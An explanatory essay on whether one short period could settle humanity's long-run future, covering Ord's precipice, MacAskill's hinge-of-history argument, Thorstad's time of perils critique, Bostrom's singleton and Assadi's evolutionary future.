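# Could a single moment decide the long-run future?

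## What would count as a decisive moment

Human civilisation could last for a very long time, and writers who study its prospects disagree about what will determine its course. Some expect the main influence to be one short period, perhaps a single event such as a nuclear war or the arrival of machines more capable than people. Others expect the future to result from many smaller changes that add up, with no single decisive moment.

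The philosopher Toby Ord is among those who expect a short period. In *The Precipice* (2020), he dates its start to the first atomic bomb, which gave humanity the power to destroy itself. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten centuries would be about 16 per cent. Ord therefore expects the period to end within a few centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or suffer a catastrophe.

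Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history", and argues that AI could also cause one through smaller harms that slowly weaken society. Assadi departs further from Ord in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describing an "evolutionary future" that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could come about without anyone making a decisive choice, and perhaps without a decisive day.

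Some of this disagreement is about words. If an existential catastrophe is whatever destroys humanity's potential, then that potential is gone by some point in time, and one can call that time decisive even if nothing dramatic happened then. Ord accepts this usage. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes his remarks on climate change, where his main worry is that people alive now might make a much later disaster almost inevitable. In that case, the present could still be "the time of the existential catastrophe". The factual questions are whether humanity's long-run future is settled quickly and whether anything that happens during that time makes the difference.

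A decisive moment could be good rather than disastrous. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) discusses the "existential eucatastrophe", a term Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. The origin of life is a plausible past example.

### Four tests

A decisive moment is a period, short relative to what follows, that settles much of the uncertainty about the long-run future and could have settled it differently. That definition contains four tests:

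- share: how much of the uncertainty about the long run the period settles
- brevity: how short the period is beside what comes after it
- contingency: whether things could have gone otherwise
- persistence: whether the result lasts

Each can hold without the others. Suppose astronomers on a distant planet spend nearly all the time it has left working out whether their sun will burn it up. They find that it will, which settles almost everything about the planet's long run. But the work is slow, the sun would burn the planet up regardless, and a fire destroys the finding within a year, so only share holds. Only brevity holds for an eclipse that darkens a kingdom for four minutes, exactly on schedule, and changes nothing.

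A decisive moment needs both contingency and persistence. Contingency alone is common in local history. A wet summer could settle a three-century rivalry between two towns, but a generation later the victory makes no difference to anybody. A range of hills might take fifty million years to rise and last another fifty million, but its formation isn't contingent, because any geologist would have predicted it.

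A "moment" can last longer than a lifetime, since it only has to be short compared with the whole future. Ord expects the Earth to remain habitable for roughly a billion years. Three centuries is about the same fraction of that time as thirteen minutes is of an eighty-year life.

Real cases tend to pass some of the tests and only partly pass others. The main events of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which began when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, took place within a week. The crisis was also alarmingly contingent. On 27 October, as American depth charges exploded around his submarine, a Soviet captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But this submarine happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili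 Arkhipov, who refused.

Ord calls the crisis one of the pivotal moments in 200,000 years of human history, and puts the chance that it would have escalated to nuclear war at between 10 and 50 per cent. He also warns against equating a nuclear war with the end of humanity. If, for illustration, one such war in ten would have ruined humanity's prospects for good, the crisis carried a 1 to 5 per cent chance of settling the long run. By these tests, it could have been a decisive moment but probably was not, because its outcome settled rather little. Both sides kept their arsenals and the danger continued.

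However bad an event is, it must also have lasting effects to count as decisive. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in torment this century, more than the expected number of people who will live after 2200. The victims leave no descendants, and after 2200 things return to normal. The loss of value might match that of extinction, but the long-run future would be largely unchanged.

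### Lock-in and degrees of decisiveness

The astronomers' discovery changed only what people knew, which suggests that ordinary uncertainty is the wrong thing to measure. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) offers a better criterion. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost all human cognitive work, would make extremely stable institutions feasible. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having any real probability. Its examples include human extinction and a wave of space settlement in many directions that makes global coordination impossible from then on.

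The uncertainty here is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This observer knows far more than anyone alive, but still treats the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as chance. The astronomers resolved none of this observer's uncertainty, because the observer already knew the fate of their sun. On this measure, share and contingency nearly coincide, because if the observer was uncertain beforehand, things could have gone otherwise. In practice nobody has the observer's knowledge, so people have to argue for contingency case by case.

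Ord uses "lock-in" differently, for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who is able to make the change, which is often hard to specify. A society run by AI systems that dislike a certain reform may be able to carry it out but never do so. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, raises the same worry about rulers who could alter their society but won't. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty-based definition also has a drawback, because it puts a society that rashly decides to freeze itself in its present shape in the same class as one that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind.

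It also makes decisiveness a matter of degree. Uncertainty can fall by a little or a lot, and as the Forethought essay points out, there is no sharp threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction. MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or human disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future had just two possible outcomes, one good and one bad, at even odds, cutting the variance by a third would move those odds to about 79 to 21. That would be a large change for one century, though much would remain unsettled.

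Greaves meets the same difficulty in trying to pin down how large a loss makes an existential catastrophe. One version she considers compares expected values, where the expected value of the future is the value of each possible future weighted by its chance. Let E₁ be the expected value before an event, E₂ the expected value after it, and E₀ what it would be if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. The event is an existential catastrophe if

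E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − E₀)

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent, and adds that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Now set E₁ at 100 and E₀ at 0, and imagine a political takeover that cuts the expected value to 45. It counts as an existential catastrophe with α at 50 per cent and does not with α at 90 per cent.

A yes-or-no standard does no better. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that is almost certain to last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of falling. The best futures are all still possible, but a bad one is now almost certain, so it would be strange to say that little has been settled.

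Lock-in can also happen gradually. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that first makes society stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, while growing surer about which values it wants to keep. Those values could end up very stable without a sharp point at which they became so. Such a process would do well on share and persistence, but whether it meets the brevity criterion depends on how long the group takes.

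### Triggers, causes and points of no return

A trigger is an event that sets off a change for which a system was already primed. When a skier crosses a slope where snow has built up for weeks, the skier may trigger an avalanche, but the built-up snow made it possible, and the next skier would probably have set it off if this one had stayed at home. Kasirzadeh has this structure in mind for AI, with a long weakening followed by a modest shock. A dramatic event is therefore poor evidence of a decisive moment until one has some idea of what would have happened without it. If another trigger was bound to come along, the event determined little more than when the change happened.

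An event can have enormous effects and still seem too small to count as decisive. In an example from Greaves, someone helps another person across a road. This small disturbance changes who is born afterwards, and a century later one result is a permanent totalitarian takeover. Greaves finds it at least arguably strange to call the good deed a catastrophe, though she thinks one could accept that verdict without harm. The informed observer treats the DNA of future people as chance, so the good deed doesn't change that observer's odds for the long-run future. The odds change later, as the takeover becomes likely, so any decisive moment would come then.

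The point of no return is the time after which nobody can avert an outcome, whether or not anyone has noticed. It can come well before the event that people see. Greaves also gives an example of this. A dictatorship takes over the world, and most people hope to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made it permanent. If the public one day finds out, that day will feel like the catastrophe, even though the takeover had already settled the outcome.

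Convergence Analysis also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a world that goes badly wrong through AI without any distinct point at which people agree that it has gone wrong. His remark concerns what people recognise, so it is compatible with a sharp point of no return that everyone misses, although people sometimes treat it as a reason to doubt that decisive moments exist.

The point of no return may even come before anyone has the means to make an outcome permanent. The Forethought essay describes a hypothetical world government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have done something similar. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and builds its liberal ideals into the institutions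 that follow, an eighteenth-century constitution will have shaped the very long run. But a great deal would have had to go right in between, and an informed observer in the founders' time would hardly have thought the matter settled.

### Systems and actors

A complex system, such as an economy or an ecosystem, has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can predict by studying each part separately. Some complex systems have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a small further push moves the system into a different, self-sustaining state.

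Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on which of several possible earlier events occurred. A familiar example is which side of the road a country drives on. The Forethought essay treats lock-in as basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, and looks for effects that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that a singleton could be, for example, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

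A singleton could form when one agency gains a decisive lead through a technological breakthrough. Bostrom later used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. An actor with such an advantage might choose not to use it, and a singleton could also form by agreement, with no one ahead of the rest.

Agency is concentrated when one actor, or a few acting together, can deliberately determine large-scale outcomes. It is diffuse when outcomes arise from many actors' interrelated choices and nobody chooses the result. Ord illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, and climate change, which results from the combined small effects of choices made by everyone in the world. He expects the new threats from technology to be more like nuclear weapons.

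Diffuse agency can produce large and lasting results. Assadi gives the example of farming, which spread over thousands of years even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. It spread because farming societies could support more people and so tended to win fights over land. Even concentrated agency does not guarantee a decisive moment, since a world dictator might cede power or change their mind.

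A decisive moment also differs from what MacAskill calls an influential time, when a unit of resources, spent directly, does an unusually large amount of expected good. An accident that no amount of money could have influenced might still decide the long-run future.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has watched a civilisation like ours run to its end, so all the evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on some of the tests more than others. Philosophical argument bears mostly on share, especially on how surprising it would be for one period out of so many to settle an outsized part of the whole. Mathematical models help show when a small change has a large effect and when its effect fades. Laboratory experiments come closest to testing contingency directly, because a researcher can start several small populations from the same point and see whether they end up in the same place. Historical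 natural experiments, in which chance removes one leader and spares another, apply the same idea to real states with much less control.

The history of life and of human societies is evidence about persistence, and it includes some changes that lasted and many more that did not. Scenario analysis can show that a sudden or a gradual route to catastrophe is coherent, but it is a weak guide to how likely either one is. Measurements and forecasts of AI progress are evidence about how brief a decisive moment could be, and about whether one developer could get far enough ahead of the others for its choices to decide anything.

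## How likely it is that any one period is the most influential

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a similar period in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which a civilisation discovers science, quickly gains the power to destroy itself, and either learns to limit that power or perishes. He called this "the time of perils", and Ord's precipice is a version of it.

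Parfit gave little argument for the claim. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) concluded that it was probably false, at least on his reading of it. He knew of two views that would make it true. One is Sagan's. The other, which he associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, could permanently set civilisation's values.

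### What makes a time influential

MacAskill published an earlier version of his argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. He uses "influence" to mean the expected good from spending resources directly instead of investing them. To explain the idea, he imagines choosing which of two altruists should get extra resources, when both care about the very long run but live at different times. The altruist who should get the resources is the one living at the more influential time.

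Influence on this measure depends heavily on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of humanity but had no way of knowing it. That person lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they never tried. Influence also depends on population. The twentieth century may have been more important overall than the seventeenth, but each person may have had less influence because about five times as many people were alive.

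He tests a bolder claim than Parfit's, that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

### The base-rate argument

The first argument against this claim starts with a prior, the probability one gives a claim before looking at the particular evidence for it. MacAskill sets his prior by reasoning as if he were a random draw from everyone who will ever live, a rule Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. If n people ever live, the prior probability of being among the m most influential is m/n. In the same way, a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland.

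The next step is to estimate n. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, with only a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people are still to come. If humanity also settles a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars, the number rises to about a trillion trillion. On the larger estimate, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion.

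Good evidence can overcome a tiny prior probability. Anyone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards sees a sequence that had a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and is right to believe it. But MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the most influential time is more like seeing the pack dealt in perfect order, which more likely means that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, poor reasoning is a likelier explanation for the claim than its being true. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to think the risk is high. The Chinese statesman Li Si made a similar claim in the third century BC, when he urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals at once because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

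Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would have to be. It multiplies the prior odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With a prior of one in a million and evidence 1,000 times likelier if the claim is true, the new odds are

(1 / 999,999) × 1,000 ≈ 1 / 1,000

so the probability rises only to about 0.1 per cent. Getting it to 10 per cent would take evidence about 111,000 times likelier if the claim is true. By comparison, MacAskill gives a factor of about 3 for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance.

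Even a factor of 1,000 may be too high. In the 2019 post he supposed that a century that isn't the hinge has about a 1 per cent chance of seeming like it, since people could easily have got that impression during the Reformation or the world wars. That limits the factor to 100. After allowing for some ways the present really is unusual, he put the probability at 0.1 to 1 per cent, but added that these numbers felt made up.

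### Whether the prior is right

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis is no longer Parfit's claim. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity might die out. MacAskill's version assumes a vast future population, so anyone who knew it was true would also know that extinction wasn't coming, and would see no urgency in preventing it.

One could instead assume only that the *expected* future population is vast, but that changes the prior. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If N were known, the chance of being among the million most influential people would be 1/N. When N is uncertain, the chance is the probability-weighted average of 1/N, written E(1/N). Using 1/E(N) instead can give a far smaller figure. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that today's population, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion,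 is the last, and a 90 per cent chance that a trillion trillion people follow. Then E(1/N) is about one in 77,000, while 1/E(N) is about one in a million trillion.

Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility that humanity ends soon. People who believe in the time of perils usually think that humanity is likely to survive it. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk this century, for example, implies a five in six chance of survival. They must therefore believe both that the future will probably be very long and that the present is its most influential period. MacAskill's tiny prior still applies to that joint claim, and in 2020 he amended his post to say that this was the claim he was arguing against.

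*Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (Shlegeris, 2020) raises a more damaging objection. If humanity has a vast future, people alive today are extremely early, among perhaps the first 100 billion out of trillions upon trillions. If about a tenth of all the people so far are alive now, then being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being this early. Someone who demands extraordinary evidence that this century is the most influential should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are this early. And someone who can't believe they are so early should conclude that the future is short, or that they live in a computer simulation, rather than that early people lack influence.

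There are also ordinary reasons to expect early people to have more influence. One disaster can wipe out a small population, but no single threat could reach every settlement once they are scattered across space. Shlegeris's objection seems to hold. If the future is long, the present is near its start, and the useful question is how much extra influence that position brings. That influence could still be spread over hundreds of early centuries.

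Ord had proposed building this into the prior in the discussion below MacAskill's 2019 post. Extinction and permanent lock-in can only happen once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman gave the example of a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the future is settled for good. It would then almost certainly be settled within a million years, leaving little to decide in a typical year that far off.

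Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a chance of 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the figure to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on a variant of the rule he favoured.

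MacAskill replied that the rule would give the first person ever to live a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were sure to follow. The rule also gives different answers depending on when one starts counting. And if exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to only three quarters, though one of them has to be. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that pre-empt later ones, or where the total population is radically uncertain. But he conceded that, counting in centuries, it gives odds of about 2,000 to 1 that the event should already have happened. Those odds are a serious problem for the 5 per cent figure. These objections don't refute the more modest idea that earlier generations deserve extra weight, which MacAskill accepts.

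### The inductive argument

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has risen over time, mainly because people have learned more. They will probably keep learning, so people in the future should be more influential than people today.

MacAskill's main example is a well-educated European in 1600, who would have believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was part of the natural order. This person knew nothing of the threat from asteroids, could have done nothing about it, and would have done better to pass their money on to people today. He thinks the same is true of 1920 and 1970, though less clearly. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, which studies the value of creating more people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book.

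The recent part of this trend is doubtful. Shulman pointed out that Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had already discussed the dangers of AI, and that many scientists had worried about germ warfare. MacAskill conceded that his claim that nobody could have known about such risks a few decades ago was "probably just wrong". Shulman also argued that the first people to work on a neglected problem tend to achieve the most per unit of effort. On that basis, 1960 may have been a better time than today to work directly on long-run risks.

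Mogensen thinks the trend would not settle whether to save even if it were real, because that decision requires comparing spending now with investing now. If the good that each can do has always risen in step, the two are worth the same today, and the upward trend is no reason to wait. Direct spending is also hard to distinguish from investment. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping a society's values through its religion as direct spending.

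Shlegeris accepts that influence may still be rising, but doubts that it can rise for long. Part of the rise comes from growing danger, and a civilisation with a very long future must eventually bring its risk close to zero. The inductive argument still gives some reason to think that people a few decades from now may well know better what to do, but it doesn't show that influence will keep growing for thousands of centuries.

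### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill grants some force to two arguments that the present is unusually influential. The first is that everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach them all. A given sum of money is also a larger share of the total than it would be in a galactic economy, and one person can communicate almost instantly with nearly everyone else. But he thinks a second planet would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which he notes is the danger that worries researchers most. Humanity could also stay in the solar system for tens of thousands of years, in which case many later centuries would share these features.

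He considers the second argument, from economic growth, the stronger one. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. If it grew by even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be a brief phase. People work through the possible inventions unusually quickly during that phase, so they are more likely to find one that decides the future. Anyone who sees a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should see at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years. But those years contain 100 centuries, so dividing the 10 per cent evenly gives each century only 0.1 per cent.

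Growth might be more uneven than that. Holden Karnofsky's *Most important century* series on Cold Takes argues that if growth speeds up again as it has before, perhaps because of AI, civilisation could reach the limits of what is possible before this century ends. In the 2019 discussion, Christiano similarly argued that growth rates have risen more than a thousandfold over human history, and that one more tenfold rise would allow more growth in the next hundred years than in all of history so far. The case for this century therefore depends heavily on forecasts of AI.

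### What the debate leaves open

Almost all of this is about the present. Giving the present century a low prior probability of being the most influential does not make it less likely that a decisive moment occurs at some point.

Suppose a civilisation lasts 1,000 centuries. In one possible history, each century settles about 0.1 per cent of the uncertainty about the civilisation's long-run future, with only trivial differences between centuries. In another, one century settles 60 per cent and the other 999 settle an average of 0.04 per cent each. If influence follows these shares, the base-rate argument gives a randomly chosen century a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most influential in either history, although only the second contains a decisive moment.

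The decisive century in the second history might not be the most influential one if its people, like the hunter-gatherer, could not see what was at stake.

### Whether the danger would pass

The time of perils hypothesis holds that risk is high for a few centuries and then falls to a very low level. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, often cite high present risk as a reason to make reducing it a priority. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that high risk can weaken their case, and shows how much that case depends on risk later falling.

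He begins with a model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) / r

which comes to 4 centuries' worth of value if r is 20 per cent, and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected value of those after it. Multiplying the two gives fv, and r drops out. Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 per cent risk, and neither is worth more than half a century of human life at its present value.

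Thorstad then assumes that the risk falls. The table shows the value he calculates for reducing this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk is 20 per cent in each dangerous century. Values are in multiples of the present century's value.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
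| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The benefit is very large only if the danger is short and is followed by nearly complete safety. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if they survive. That person should go to great lengths to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

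In the model, if the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity has only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting twenty centuries. An observer who knew this would expect extinction anyway, and events in any one century would change little except when it happened. The present can be decisive in the way Sagan and Ord suppose only if humanity can reach a safe period.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend a larger share of their resources on safety. Thorstad replies that the largest risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could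 also direct one at the Earth.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that even a constant risk might be much lower than people assume. That is fair, but accepting it means giving up the high risk estimates that Thorstad is arguing against. A bigger gap in Thorstad's argument is that he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by making a singleton possible. Ord attributes almost two thirds of this century's existential risk to AI, so a lot depends on how AI turns out. Thorstad shows that the time of perils hypothesis needs a better defence, but not that it is false.

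### Spending now or later

MacAskill's practical question is whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a fund becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years. The world would also be richer by then, but if the return is one percentage point above economic growth, the fund's share of the world economy still grows sevenfold. If a given share buys as much influence then as it does now, today's opportunities would have to be more than seven times as good to justify spending the money now.

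A 1 per cent chance each year of losing the whole fund, for instance through war or confiscation, would cancel that sevenfold gain almost exactly. Shlegeris adds that if money can compound for so long, people who live early have extraordinary power as investors. The base-rate argument should then cast just as much doubt on that power.

Gregory Lewis pointed out in the 2019 discussion that, for this decision, we only need to compare the present with times when money saved now could still be spent, perhaps the next thousand years. What happens in a billion years hardly matters. MacAskill accepts this, but still thinks it unlikely that today is the most influential of those times.

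Spending now can be justified even if the probability is low. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that even a 0.1 per cent chance of living at the most influential time might justify large efforts to reduce near-term risks, because so much would be at stake. He favoured a mix of spending now and saving for later. Lewis suggested watching for unusual evidence. If the probability for the current decade rose from one in a million to 1 per cent, and was unlikely to be that high again for a thousand years, it might be right to drop everything else.

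MacAskill has since moved towards Parfit's view. His 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, includes a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". He now thinks that AI could compress a century of progress into less than a decade, and that humanity is entering one of its most critical periods.

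## Concentrated and diffuse agency

Suppose a hundred herders share a field. An extra cow brings its owner 1 unit of profit but costs the herders 2 units in total through lost grass. The owner bears only a hundredth of that cost, so gains 0.98 units overall. If all hundred add a cow, each gains 1 unit but loses 2. Everyone ends up worse off, even though each made the most profitable choice whatever the others did. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Assadi uses grazing to explain it in a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*.

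Someone who owned all the cattle would bear all the harm from overgrazing, and so would leave the extra cows at home. Sole ownership also makes the outcome depend more on one person's decision. If one of the hundred herders decides to remove an extra cow, the field still has 99 too many, whereas a sole owner could remove all the extra cows, letting the field recover. The main reason to link concentrated agency with decisive moments is that when one actor decides for everyone, an accident of that actor's character or mood can change the whole outcome. Among many actors, the outcome depends on how each responds to the rest, and one person's choice often makes little difference.

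Yet the number of actors matters less than whether they can act together. A hundred herders who can agree on a grazing limit and enforce it will treat the field much as one owner would.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom defined the singleton broadly enough to cover any arrangement that gives a whole world this ability, including a world government. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold the same values, and he would count those values and everyone who holds them as a single agency. Another example is a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people followed it and could catch cheats, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. A singleton could also be a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise stays almost undetectable in daily life. People in any of these worlds could still pursue different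 goals, as they do in a liberal democracy. But a government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are expensive even without war, and could end in extinction. Settlers racing across space might burn up the resources they were racing for, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. A state or small group with a decisive technological lead might use it to seize enormous wealth. That group might become a singleton, but a singleton formed earlier could have shared the benefits more fairly. Evolution might also favour kinds of people or minds that lead to a dystopia, and a singleton could change which traits succeed.

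The main danger of a singleton is that a bad one could ruin a whole civilisation, because the usual correctives would be gone. At present, a country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its rivals. Some of its people leave, foreign technology comes in, and better-run countries give reformers a model to copy. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi gives the example of the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly because its leaders could see that other countries were doing better. The economist Bryan Caplan points out that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force would be risky in a world with several strong powers, though trying to prevent one could be risky too.

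Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. Assadi describes the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The trend is weak evidence because the final step, unlike the earlier ones, would leave no outside competitor. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, while wider use of cryptography might obstruct the kinds that rely on strong central control.

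A catastrophe could hasten the process. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. If a third world war led to a singleton, historians might call the war decisive. But if most governments were already moving towards union, the war would have been only a trigger.

### What could hold competition back

Assadi draws on Bostrom's argument to ask how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves every major power a little unhappy still counts as chosen, as does competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election. The test is what people would have chosen beforehand, because competition can change what people want, and those who come out of it may well like the result.

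One of Assadi's examples is digital minds, which could be easy to copy and edit. If the most productive ones get copied most, digital minds might gradually lose traits that don't help them work, such as an interest in music. In an extreme case that Bostrom raised, they could stop being conscious.

Rich societies today seem to have plenty of freedom to ignore such pressures. Assadi replies that incomes are high because economic growth has outpaced population growth, which may not last. If growth meets physical limits and population catches up, people will have less to spare for anything that doesn't help them compete. Elias Schmied similarly argues in *The Darwinian Honeymoon* that a competitive process can at first keep growing most easily by satisfying some group of agents and putting them to work, but that something fitter than that group is likely to emerge later. Neither argument shows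 that the change is near, and Assadi accepts that whether population must eventually catch up is debatable.

Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage.

A world government could ban practices that help people compete but have unwanted long-run effects. For example, it could assign property rights in space so that settlers would not have to sacrifice everything else for speed. It might form by consent, as when the American states replaced a loose confederation with a stronger federal constitution. It might also form by conquest, if one country's economy far outgrew the others. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent with the Industrial Revolution, and a similar leap by a country that already had 15 per cent could leave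 it with nearly all of world output. Even then, nuclear weapons might let a much poorer country resist conquest.

Strong multilateral coordination would have the same effect without a world government. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were in danger of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who cheated took fish from a neighbour who had reason to object, so the system needed no police. Governments also coordinated to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

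Agreements between great powers are harder, and Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's work on war to explain why. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each side hides its true strength, or because they can't trust each other to keep it. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they agree to give it 60 per cent of the disputed land. The extra land makes it stronger, and nothing stops it from trying to take the rest later.

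The two countries could deposit large sums with a neutral party, which would confiscate the money of either one that cheated. More speculatively, they could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce the agreement on their own. But each side would have to trust a machine that the other had helped to build. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, asked entrants to write code for inspecting dismantled nuclear weapons. The code had to look honest to expert readers while accepting fakes. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could have pretended to disarm while keeping its weapons. A programming language that allows formal proofs of what a program does might have blocked this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what the proof covered.

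If defense had a strong advantage, groups would not need any agreement, because each could ignore its competitors. Farmers replaced hunter-gatherers across most of the world, but for a long time they could not reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some islanders still live by hunting and gathering. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies in the same way.

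Protection from attack may not be enough. Assadi imagines a peaceful universe in which whoever reaches a star first keeps it forever. Even there, the people most obsessed with reaching stars could end up with most of them. Carl Shulman has suggested that people with other goals could avoid this by gathering resources as fast as anyone else and turning to those goals once they are safe.

### A lower bound

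If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability must be at least the probability that they all fail. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that these chances are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The product is

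0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245

or roughly one in four. Assadi's own figures give about one in ten.

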